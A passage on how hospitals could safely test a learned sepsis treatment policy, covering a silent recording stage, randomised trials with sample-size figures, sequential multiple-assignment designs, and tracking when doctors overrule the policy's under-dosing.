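Kallus and Zhou recommend using sensitivity analysis to guide further research, including randomised trials, but not to replace those trials. Park and colleagues mention ethical concerns about testing learned sepsis policies on patients. An obvious concern is that these policies may under-treat the sickest patients. Hospitals can reduce this risk by testing in stages.

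In a silent first stage, the system would produce recommendations for current patients, but doctors would not see them. Before choosing each dose, the doctors would record what the database lacks, such as whether the patient's skin is mottled and how ill the patient looks on a five-point scale. Researchers could then check whether these observations predict the dose and the risk of death among patients in the same state. If they do, researchers could estimate how strongly hidden severity is related to both, instead of guessing. They could also check whether the system recommends lower doses than doctors give to the patients who look sickest.

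In the next stage, researchers would randomly assign patients to care with or without the system's advice. In the worked example, mortality would be 16% if doctors always followed the low-dose advice and 12.4% under usual care. A trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Among severe patients, mortality would be 60% with the advice and 42% under usual care, so each group would need only about 120 severe patients, or about 600 patients overall. But researchers can analyse severe patients separately only if someone rated severity before the assignment, since the treatment could affect later ratings.

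A policy also makes a series of decisions, but a single random assignment compares only whole courses of care. A *sequential, multiple assignment, randomised trial* assigns treatment at random at more than one point. Namkoong and colleagues use a simulator based on one such trial, which studied speech therapies for autistic children, with decision points at the start and at week 12. A sepsis trial could randomise the first treatment, then randomise again after six hours for patients whose lactate was still rising. Doctors would have to consider both options acceptable, and patients who deteriorated would need rescue treatment, as in the fluid trials.

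The researchers would need to record the doses patients received, deaths at each level of severity, and harms from both too much and too little treatment. They would also need to record how often doctors overruled the policy's advice, and whether they gave more treatment or less. If doctors raised the dose whenever the advice was too low for a very sick patient, the trial might show no increase in deaths even though the policy under-treats such patients. The same policy could then cause deaths in a hospital where doctors followed it more closely.
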